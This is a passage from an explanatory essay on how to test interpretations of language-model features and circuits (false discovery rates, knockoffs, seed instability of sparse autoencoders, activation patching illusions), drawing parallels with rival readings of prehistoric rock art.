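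The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature must then pass at a level of 0.0000005. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it also discards many real ones. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a compromise, which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of discoveries that are false. The researcher lists the $m$ results in order of their p-values, smallest first. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature is irrelevant.) The researcher then finds the last position $k$ on the list at which

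$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. Everything down to that position counts as a discovery.

Suppose we test ten features and choose $q = 0.05$. The four largest p-values are all above 0.2, and the other six are as follows:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
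| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first four features count as discoveries, including the third, even though it missed its own limit. All six would have counted without a correction, and only the first with the Bonferroni correction.

The calculation must include every feature that the researcher tested. Someone who looks through 100,000 features, picks the ten that seem most interesting and corrects for ten tests has not corrected for the search. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive dependence, but features in the same dictionary can overlap in complicated ways.

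### Knockoff features

Knockoffs are a way to handle this overlap. For every real feature, the researcher generates a fake one as a control, with the same pattern of correlations with the other features but made without looking at the answers. If the real feature predicts the answers no better than the fake one, there is no reason to believe it is related to them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to the smallest Pythia model. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 extracts from film reviews, and made a knockoff of each. A single statistical model then predicted whether each extract was positive or negative from all 1,024 variables. This model gave each variable a weight and pushed weak weights towards zero. The score for feature $j$ was the difference in size between its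 own weight and its knockoff's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a feature is irrelevant, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with scores below $-t$ is therefore a fair estimate of how many irrelevant features have scores above $t$. The method chooses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \leq -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \geq t} \leq q$$

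Enkhbayar set $q$ to 0.1 and got a threshold of 0.158, which 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored $-0.158$ or lower. If the assumptions hold, at most about 13 of the 129 discoveries would be false on average.

The main assumption is doubtful, though, because the knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution, while a sparse feature is zero most of the time. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only about 5% of the extracts. A Gaussian knockoff of it would hardly ever be exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart, and the argument that they are interchangeable holds only approximately. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the guarantee depends on this Gaussian approximation. Testing the method on artificial features whose relevance is known would help show how often it goes wrong.

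Some of Enkhbayar's other conclusions are weaker. The paper treats the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations. But a feature for recipes might be meaningful and have no bearing on film reviews, and the test may also have missed some relevant features. The selected features scored 5.4 times the size of the average rejected score, which the paper presents as good evidence. But the method selected them for their high scores, so a gap was inevitable. The largest quarter of 512 random numbers would also be well above the rest. A fairer check would measure both groups again on new reviews.

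### What a control leaves open

Suppose the "Russian text" feature appears in a trained network, nothing like it appears in random versions of the network, and it survives a correction for multiple tests. All of this would be equally true if the feature responded to the Cyrillic alphabet. Comparison with a random network cannot show which label is right, because a trained network could have learned either. More than one reading usually fits the same evidence, and the comparison rules out only those in which the result has nothing to do with training.

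Knockoffs have a similar limit. The calculation doesn't use labels, so its result is the same whatever anyone calls the feature. If enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, it might select a feature that responds to exclamation marks, and somebody could still label that feature "admiration".

A label can also accurately describe a feature in a random network. The feature in the untrained model did respond to "trainers", so "the word trainers" would have been an accurate label. The control counts against the further claim that the network had learned a concept. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect. Those experiments need their own controls, such as an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

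The same goes for rock art. Suppose archaeologists established that only people with altered vision invent a certain kind of spiral. Finding one in an Irish tomb would then be good evidence that altered vision played some part in the spiral's history. But migraine, fatigue and drugs can all produce geometric visions, and we could not tell from the spiral which was responsible or what the design meant to the people who built the tomb. The carver might have copied it from an older stone without ever having had a vision.

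## Rival readings that fit the same evidence

A pebble from Barma Grande, one of the Grimaldi caves on the Italian Riviera, is engraved with zigzags and chevrons. Lewis-Williams and Dowson interpreted the separate chevrons as pieces of a zigzag that had broken up, as patterns do in altered states of consciousness. Alexander Marshack, who studied Ice Age engravings under a microscope, had proposed in 1972 that the marks recorded three lunar months.

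Whitney Davis compared the two readings in his comment on Lewis-Williams and Dowson's article, and thought Marshack's explained more. Marshack's reading accounted for almost every line and for the overall arrangement, whereas "fragmentation" explained only why there were chevrons as well as zigzags. The trance reading has the advantage of applying to a great many objects. Lewis-Williams and Dowson defended it mainly on that ground in their reply and did not discuss the pebble again.

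Davis also allowed that a notation might have developed from shapes that people first saw in trance. The visual system would then explain where the shapes came from, while the calendar would explain what someone used them for. The readings conflict only if both are meant to explain what the marks on this pebble meant.

A close fit to the marks is less impressive if the reader had many choices in how to interpret them. The moon reaches one of its four main phases about every 7.4 days. Suppose a reader divides the marks into groups and accepts a boundary between groups if it falls within a day of a phase. Three days in every 7.4 qualify, so about 41% of randomly placed boundaries would pass, and five random boundaries would all pass about 1% of the time. If the reader can also choose the day on which the record starts, the chance that all five pass rises to about 7%. Every decision about which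 scratches count as marks raises it further. These allowances are invented, not Marshack's, but any lunar reading has to make similar ones.

In 1989 Francesco d'Errico challenged lunar readings after examining engraved pebbles from the very end of the Ice Age. The grooves suggested that someone had cut the marks with one tool in a short time, rather than one by one over several weeks. The Barma Grande pebble is older, so his finding doesn't settle its meaning, but it shows how physical evidence could count against a lunar reading.

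Robert Layton complained that nobody had weighed the trance theory against its alternatives, and the same complaint applies equally to Marshack. Layton sorted claims about the Ice Age into those established beyond reasonable doubt, those inferred on a balance of probabilities, and mere possibilities, and he asked which kind the trance theory was. He also suggested checking, for example, whether the supposed entoptic signs appear only beside one another or only in certain kinds of place. Lewis-Williams and Dowson had already found that the forms were much more prominent in San engravings than in San paintings. They could not explain why, and the difference is awkward for the theory because people with similar beliefs apparently made both.

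### When more of the same evidence does not help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the available observations equally well. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot work out the numbers by measuring the total more precisely or more often. Non-identifiability differs from ordinary noise, which averages out as data accumulate.

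Rival readings can fit the same evidence for two reasons. One is underspecification, where the observations are too limited to single out one explanation. For example, if enthusiastic film reviewers always use both words of praise and exclamation marks, a classifier that relies on the praise and one that relies on the exclamation marks might predict equally well whether a review is favourable. The other is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. A model might answer "Paris" because one route through the network retrieves the capital of France and another responds to a mention of the Eiffel Tower. A researcher who found only one of these routes could think the explanation complete.

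Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting the explanations they accept, for instance to the simplest ones, but this only helps if the restriction suits the network. Overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as blocking both routes at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with methods that look for predictive patterns, including sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with methods that alter the network.

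The pebble's meaning is underspecified, because too little evidence survives to choose between reading it as a vision and reading it as a calendar. Rock art can also be overdetermined. A painter might have had two reasons to paint a bison, each sufficient on its own, and scholars who argued over the real reason would then be wrong to assume there was only one.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

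In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for their possible explanations to be listed. One network had two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another is to check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. They give the same answers but take different steps:

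| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside the network may not reveal which steps it takes, because the researcher has to decide which of a neuron's activations count as true and which as false. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. Its activations for the four possible input pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The same neuron computes "A or B" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if we set it between 1 and 2.

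Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task on their own. They found 85 that made no mistakes. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of 535.8 different arrangements of logical steps, for a total of 45,543 readings.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They tested these places with interventions, changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. The match was perfect in 159 places, including some for each algorithm. This is more worrying than the ambiguity of a single neuron, because researchers usually regard interventions as the way to settle such questions.

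As the middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The counts are too low because the researchers left out the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

Counting explanations exaggerates some of the rivalry between them. Two circuits count as different explanations even if the only difference is one extra neuron, and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. Physics also has rival formulations of mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control a network. That standard does not help an auditor who wants to know which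 computation the network actually performs.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer readings, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model does many more things, which might constrain it in the same way, but it is also much larger. In a somewhat bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits.

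Researchers can check whether a method keeps finding the same circuit in a language model, even though nobody can list every circuit the model contains. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. One task was to continue a sentence with a year later than the one it mentioned. They drew 100 random resamples of the examples for each task and repeated the whole circuit search on each resample. They also paraphrased prompts and varied settings that researchers choose more or less by habit. The circuits changed substantially in nearly every comparison.

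Noise can also produce this instability, so it doesn't prove non-identifiability. Exact measurements in GPT-2 small showed that a connection's importance varied widely between inputs. There may therefore be no single circuit for the task, only an average over inputs that the model handles differently. Either way, a diagram from one run of the search is weak evidence that the model has that circuit and no other.

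### How the dictionary divides a concept

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also only one way of dividing up the activations. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, keeping even the order of the data the same. They then paired features across the resulting dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

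"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" counted a feature as shared between two training runs if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each. Matched directions could therefore be up to about 45 degrees apart, which is still much closer than two random directions usually are. Two runs with dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Runs with smaller dictionaries on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of eight others.

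Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active. Its partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have known about this feature.

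Agreement depends on the method. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for an older kind of autoencoder, which penalises total feature strength, than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries of the older kind had found more than 90% of features shared.

A feature found in one dictionary may fail to reappear in another for two reasons. Both dictionaries may be correct but incomplete, each missing features that the other found. Or they may describe the same thing in different terms, as two surveyors would if one measured a field along north and east axes and the other along north-east and north-west axes.

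Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found good evidence for the surveyors. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

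As a group, the features that almost never reappeared occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones did. This part was much the same from run to run, but the autoencoders divided it into features differently.

Unstable features also mattered less. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of unstable labels and 32.0% of stable ones. These results are reassuring for anyone interested mainly in broad concepts, but the feature an auditor needs can be rare and unstable.

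A larger dictionary can also replace one general feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. A "Russian text" feature might become separate features for Russian news, Russian fiction and Russian comments in code, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a layer represents "starts with L" by the direction (1, 0) and the animal by (0, 1), so the activation for "lion" is (1, 1). An autoencoder could learn those two directions and use each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Or it could keep (1, 0) and learn (0.71, 0.71) for "lion", which reproduces the activation with one feature at a strength of about 1.41. A penalty on total strength favours the second option. The "starts with L" feature then responds to "lamp" and "lemon" but not to "lion", because the "lion" feature has absorbed that information.

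A reader who saw only the labels might wrongly conclude that the model did not detect the first letter of "lion". But absorption probably does not explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of it in the layers they studied, though the available test was not designed for that type of layer.

Archaeologists make similar choices when they classify motifs. Lewis-Williams and Dowson treated ladder shapes as fragments of grids. A researcher who gave ladders their own category would count fewer grids on the same walls and might reach a different conclusion about how common entoptic forms were.

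### Evidence that favours one reading over another

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one reading over another. For two readings $R_1$ and $R_2$ and some evidence $E$, Bayes' rule becomes

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid E)}{P(R_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R_1)}{P(E \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

The last term is the odds before anyone saw the evidence, and the term before it is the likelihood ratio.

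Suppose the readings "Russian text" and "Cyrillic text" each predict a feature's behaviour correctly 95% of the time. A response to a Russian passage then has a 95% chance under both readings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A thousand more Russian passages wouldn't change them either. A response to a Bulgarian passage has a 5% chance under "Russian text" and a 95% chance under "Cyrillic text", so it shifts the odds by a factor of 19 towards "Cyrillic text". If the two readings were equally likely before, the probability of "Russian text" falls from 50% to 5%.

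The thousand Russian passages count heavily against "English text" and against the idea that the feature responds at random. Such evidence is easy to misjudge, because a researcher whose favourite label passes test after test is right to become more confident in it, but the same results may add just as much support to a rival nobody has thought of.

Drawings by living San people also fit two readings. Richard Katz asked shamans to draw themselves, and they drew spirals and zigzags, while people who had never entered trance drew simple stick figures. This suggests that trance affects how people draw, rather than that everybody draws zigzags. Katz thought the shapes represented the sensation of energy boiling up the spine, but Lewis-Williams and Dowson thought they were probably entoptic patterns that the shamans had seen. Shamans would draw zigzags under either reading, so the drawings don't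 show which is right.

The likelihood ratio also helps to judge Davis's argument about the pebble. Suppose the trance reading would have been equally happy with any of 10,000 arrangements of marks and the lunar reading with any of 100, and the actual arrangement satisfies both. Each reading spreads its predictions evenly over the arrangements it allows, so the ratio is

$$\frac{1/100}{1/10{,}000} = 100$$

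in favour of the moon. Davis was therefore right to prefer a reading that commits itself to details. But if Marshack could have chosen among 100 lunar schemes after seeing the pebble, each with its own 100 arrangements, then his method also allows 10,000 and the advantage disappears. The numbers are invented. The argument depends on how many other schemes he would have accepted, which is hard to reconstruct after the event.

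### Cables of evidence

A single observation seldom settles a question in archaeology, so researchers combine several. In a 1989 article, *Archaeological cables and tacking*, Wylie used an image that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, but an argument built like a cable can hold even if each strand of evidence is thin and a few of them break.

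In *Seeing and Construing*, Lewis-Williams (1995) interpreted a motif in southern African rock art. He rejected the fashionable idea that archaeologists can read their material like a text, and instead combined three kinds of evidence: variations in the art itself, nineteenth- and twentieth-century records of the San, and studies of altered states of consciousness. He argued that together they suggested the motif was associated with the ways shamans broke through into the spirit world.

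If three independent strands in a cable of evidence each favour a reading by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 27 to 1. But strands that share an assumption are not independent, and if that assumption is false, they can all fail at once.

Imagine three tests of the label "Russian text" against its rival "Cyrillic text". One uses strongly activating passages, and the others are the detection and fuzzing tests. A correct label has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the text collection contains plenty of Bulgarian and Ukrainian, "Russian text" has only a 30% chance of passing when "Cyrillic text" is the truth. But if the collection contains no Cyrillic except Russian, the wrong label passes as easily as the right one. Suppose there is an even chance that the collection is of this unhelpful kind, and that the tests are otherwise independent. When the label passes all three, the likelihood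 ratio is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.3^3 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3} \approx 1.9$$

Together, the tests seemed to favor one reading by 27 to 1, but they favor it by less than 2 to 1. More tests on the same collection would never raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because their success may only mean that the collection cannot distinguish between the readings. Checking which languages the collection contains would help more than running a hundred further tests.

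Lewis-Williams's strands of evidence are not fully independent either. He interprets the San metaphors as descriptions of trance, and this helps determine which details of the paintings seem significant. If he has misunderstood the metaphors, both the metaphors and the paintings become weaker evidence, and only the laboratory strand is unaffected.

Two rival readings can also share a false assumption. Marshack saw a scalloped design on a bone from Pech de l'Azé, in France, supposedly about 300,000 years old, and traced similar shapes through later periods as a continuing tradition of symbols. Lewis-Williams and Dowson attributed the shapes' persistence to the nervous system. In 1997, d'Errico and Paola Villa concluded that the grooves on the bone were natural channels left by blood vessels. If so, nobody engraved the bone, and neither reading explains its grooves.

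Paulo and Belrose came across a similar case in interpretability. Another team had used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably helped the matching succeed, so the result was weaker evidence than it appeared that features carried over from layer to layer.

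New evidence for a feature label is useful if it could succeed or fail for different reasons from the existing evidence. Text from another source removes the dependence on one collection. Most labels describe only a feature's input, but the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce give evidence about its effect on the output. A classifier trained directly on the model's activations can show whether they contain information about Russian, without relying on the dictionary. Interventions, the subject of the next section, test whether the model uses that information.

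A feature's recurrence under several seeds is more limited evidence. It makes the feature unlikely to be an accident of the starting point, but all the runs share the same data and the same preference for sparse descriptions. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning, and a feature could appear in all 96 runs with the wrong label each time.

### How a feature developed during training

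Researchers often leave out one strand of evidence, a feature's history. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra coined the title phrase for methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how it developed. She compares them to an old European belief that a nesting bird was honoured to receive a cuckoo's egg and fed the guest out of Christian hospitality. People who consider how the behaviour evolved see the bird instead as the victim of a parasite.

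Saphra suggests that a feature's history could change its interpretation in several ways. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the model relied on it early in training and later learned something better. It may be a side effect that never did anything useful. Or it may depend on another feature that had to come first, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. A label based on the feature's strongest activations in the finished model could be the same in all three cases.

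Saphra also describes two rival readings that training history can help separate. In some language models, words that are closely connected in a sentence's grammar have similar internal representations. This could mean that the model represents grammatical structure, or only that such words often occur together, as "football" and "match" do. Either reading would explain the similarity in the finished model. Saphra thinks the evidence from training favours grammar for some models, because they learn short connections first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

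Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into groups that handled unfamiliar examples differently. They suspected that training had trapped the classifiers in different solutions, but one group might have been slower and would have joined the other with more time. The researchers couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they examined copies saved during training. Models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it as training went on, which supported the original idea, although some others moved to the better group.

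Such checks take little compute when the saved copies already exist, as they do for Pythia, but they are less simple for dictionary features. If someone trains a new autoencoder on each saved copy, a feature may appear or vanish because the dictionary has divided the activations differently, not because the model has changed. Training several autoencoders with different random seeds on each copy would show how much change to expect from the seed alone.

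A feature's origin also does not settle its present role. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them could fly, but a swallow also uses its wing feathers to fly. Similarly, a feature that first detected Cyrillic letters might later help the model recognise Russian. Saphra accepts that watching a model develop cannot answer every question, and that claims about what causes its behaviour require interventions.

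## Testing a reading by changing the network

Archaeologists can experiment on how people made a mark. Andrea Arcà thought engravers at Valcamonica made the pecked circles by sharpening their quartz tools, and archaeologists could test this by striking quartz against similar rock. They can also put living volunteers into altered states and ask them to draw. But they cannot change one thing in the engraver's mind and see whether the circles still appear.

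Interpretability researchers can test their reading of a feature by changing the network. If they think a feature means "Russian text", they can remove it partway through a computation, leave everything else as it was, and see how the output changes. Such experiments can show whether the network uses the feature, which activations alone cannot show. They can also mislead, because a changed network may behave in ways the original never does.

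### Four tests of a label

A test of necessity removes the feature, and a test of sufficiency strengthens it. An interchange test copies its value from one input's run into another's, and a test of specificity checks what else changed. For the label "Russian text", they work like this:

| Test | Intervention | What the label predicts | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the feature while the model reads Russian | The model continues the text less well | The removal may have damaged something else |
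| Sufficiency | Strengthen the feature while the model reads English | The model starts to write Russian | The model may normally choose its language another way |
| Interchange | Copy the feature's value from a Russian text into a Bulgarian one | The model continues in Russian | The copied value may act through an unusual route |
| Specificity | Make any of these changes and measure other abilities | Arithmetic and French stay the same | Nobody can measure every ability |

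A feature can pass one test and fail another. For example, removing a feature might make the model's Russian worse, yet activating it in an English text might have no effect because later layers respond to it only when Cyrillic letters are also present.

Interchange tests are usually called activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a typical case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

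Interchange is also a good way to choose between rival labels. For example, two weather reports might have the same content, one in Russian and one in Bulgarian. If the feature detects Russian, its value is high in the first and low in the second, so copying the value from the Russian report to the Bulgarian one should push the continuation towards Russian. If it detects Cyrillic, the two values are about equal and copying changes almost nothing. Ablation also separates the labels, because removing a Cyrillic feature should make the model worse at continuing Bulgarian as well as Russian.

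### Keeping what the autoencoder missed

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly. Writing $e$ for the part it misses, the activation is

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

To edit a feature, a researcher changes its strength in $z$, which gives a new list $z'$. The obvious next step is to put $b + Dz'$ back into the network in place of $h$. But this also deletes $e$, so any change in the output combines the effect of the feature with damage from poor reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

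$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $b$ is zero, and the activation on a Russian sentence is (2, 0.6). The dictionary represents it as the "Russian text" feature, with direction (1, 0), at strength 2. The reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (0, 0.6). Removing the feature while keeping the error gives (0, 0.6), whereas the obvious method, which discards the error, gives (0, 0). If later layers use the second neuron to track grammar, the obvious method will produce ungrammatical Russian, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the feature handles grammar.

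The problem shows up in a null edit, where the researcher encodes the activation, changes nothing, and puts the result back. The error-preserving method returns the original activation, (2, 0.6). The obvious method returns (2, 0), so the output may change even though the researcher hasn't edited any feature.

Keeping the error can also make the feature seem less important than the information it stands for. If the dictionary captured only some of what the layer encodes about Russian, the rest is in $e$ and survives the ablation. And $h'$ may still be an activation the network could not produce by itself.

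### A successful patch through an unused route

Makelov and colleagues found that an interchange test can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use the direction being patched. In the simplest example, the activations have two coordinates, and the output depends only on the second. The two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (-1, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate, so the output is 0 for both.

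Patching along a direction $v$ of length one changes the target activation just enough to match the source along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

Let $v$ be $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from (1, 0) into (-1, 0). The two activations measure $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

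$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

Patching has changed the output from 0 to 1 through a coordinate that was zero in both inputs. The direction $v$ combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but is the same in both inputs. Patching either part alone would not change the output. Patching along $v$ does, because the difference in the disconnected part also shifts the dormant part.

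Copying the entire activation gives (1, 0) and would also leave the output at 0, because the rest of the activation, along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, cancels the effect of $v$. Patching only that direction gives (0, -1) and an output of -1.

A real network usually also has a genuine route, and patching the false one can have exactly the same effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues built a small network that turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, carried by the third coordinate. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the activation to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the third coordinate had been patched.

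### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using unfinished passages such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some components detect which name appears twice and pass on its position, and later components use that position to pick the other name. A block of neurons between these two groups seemed to contribute very little.

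The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the block of neurons and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders should make the model choose the wrong name. They tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates:

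| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | How often the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block of neurons | -8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

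The middle column measures log-odds, so a fall of 100% leaves the model with no preference. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. For a sentence with those odds, a 46.7% fall in log-odds would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1.

The direction in the block looks like the two-coordinate example. It had a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that provably cannot affect the output was removed. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Blocks like this have plenty of room for such directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

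The direction in the residual stream held up much better, keeping most of its effect without the disconnected part, defined here as the part that the later name-picking components do not read. Its cosine similarity with the direction those components are most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject patching along directions, but they ask for evidence about the effect's route through the network as well as the output.

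They found the same illusion for facts. In a larger GPT-2 model, patching along a single direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole block that contained the direction had almost no effect. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of layers where the model didn't seem to store it.

### The reply and later work

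In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of distributed representations. They mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects sound directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, -0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch along the remaining (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction.

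The part left after this calculation is shorter than length one, but the patching formula requires length one. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the sound direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates can swap the roles of the two directions. They consider the distinction meaningful in GPT-2, where the disconnected part belongs to one component and the genuine route passes through others.

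Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the block made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in log-odds can reflect an unimportant change. For example, the log-odds fall by about 50% when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

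Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may do no more than produce one particular answer. A direction trained on many facts and tested on others would be much better evidence.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than the exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found that the block carries hardly any information about the position of the names. They disagree about what to call a direction that still changes the answer. Labelling the direction "the model keeps the name's position here" would be wrong on either account.

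*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) treats the problem more generally. It compares every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, as in the two-coordinate example, where 1 and -1 add up to 0.

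In six small language models, copying a learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" moved the model's verdict about 10% as far as replacing the entire review did, while copying only the learned direction moved it 86% as far as replacing the review. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz stopped the patch from changing which words the model attended to.

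Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which usually rewards a direction for changing the output more, with no penalty for changing it too much. When they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess vanished. To check whether the whole activation contains a second feature that partly cancels the first, they used sentences in which only the subject changed between singular and plural. The excess in the last activation before the output was about as large as before.

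Their comparison measures the size of an effect and cannot by itself identify an illusion. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), while the illusory direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The clearest warning sign is a learned direction that has an effect where the whole activation has no detectable effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such a result as evidence that the network uses that location.

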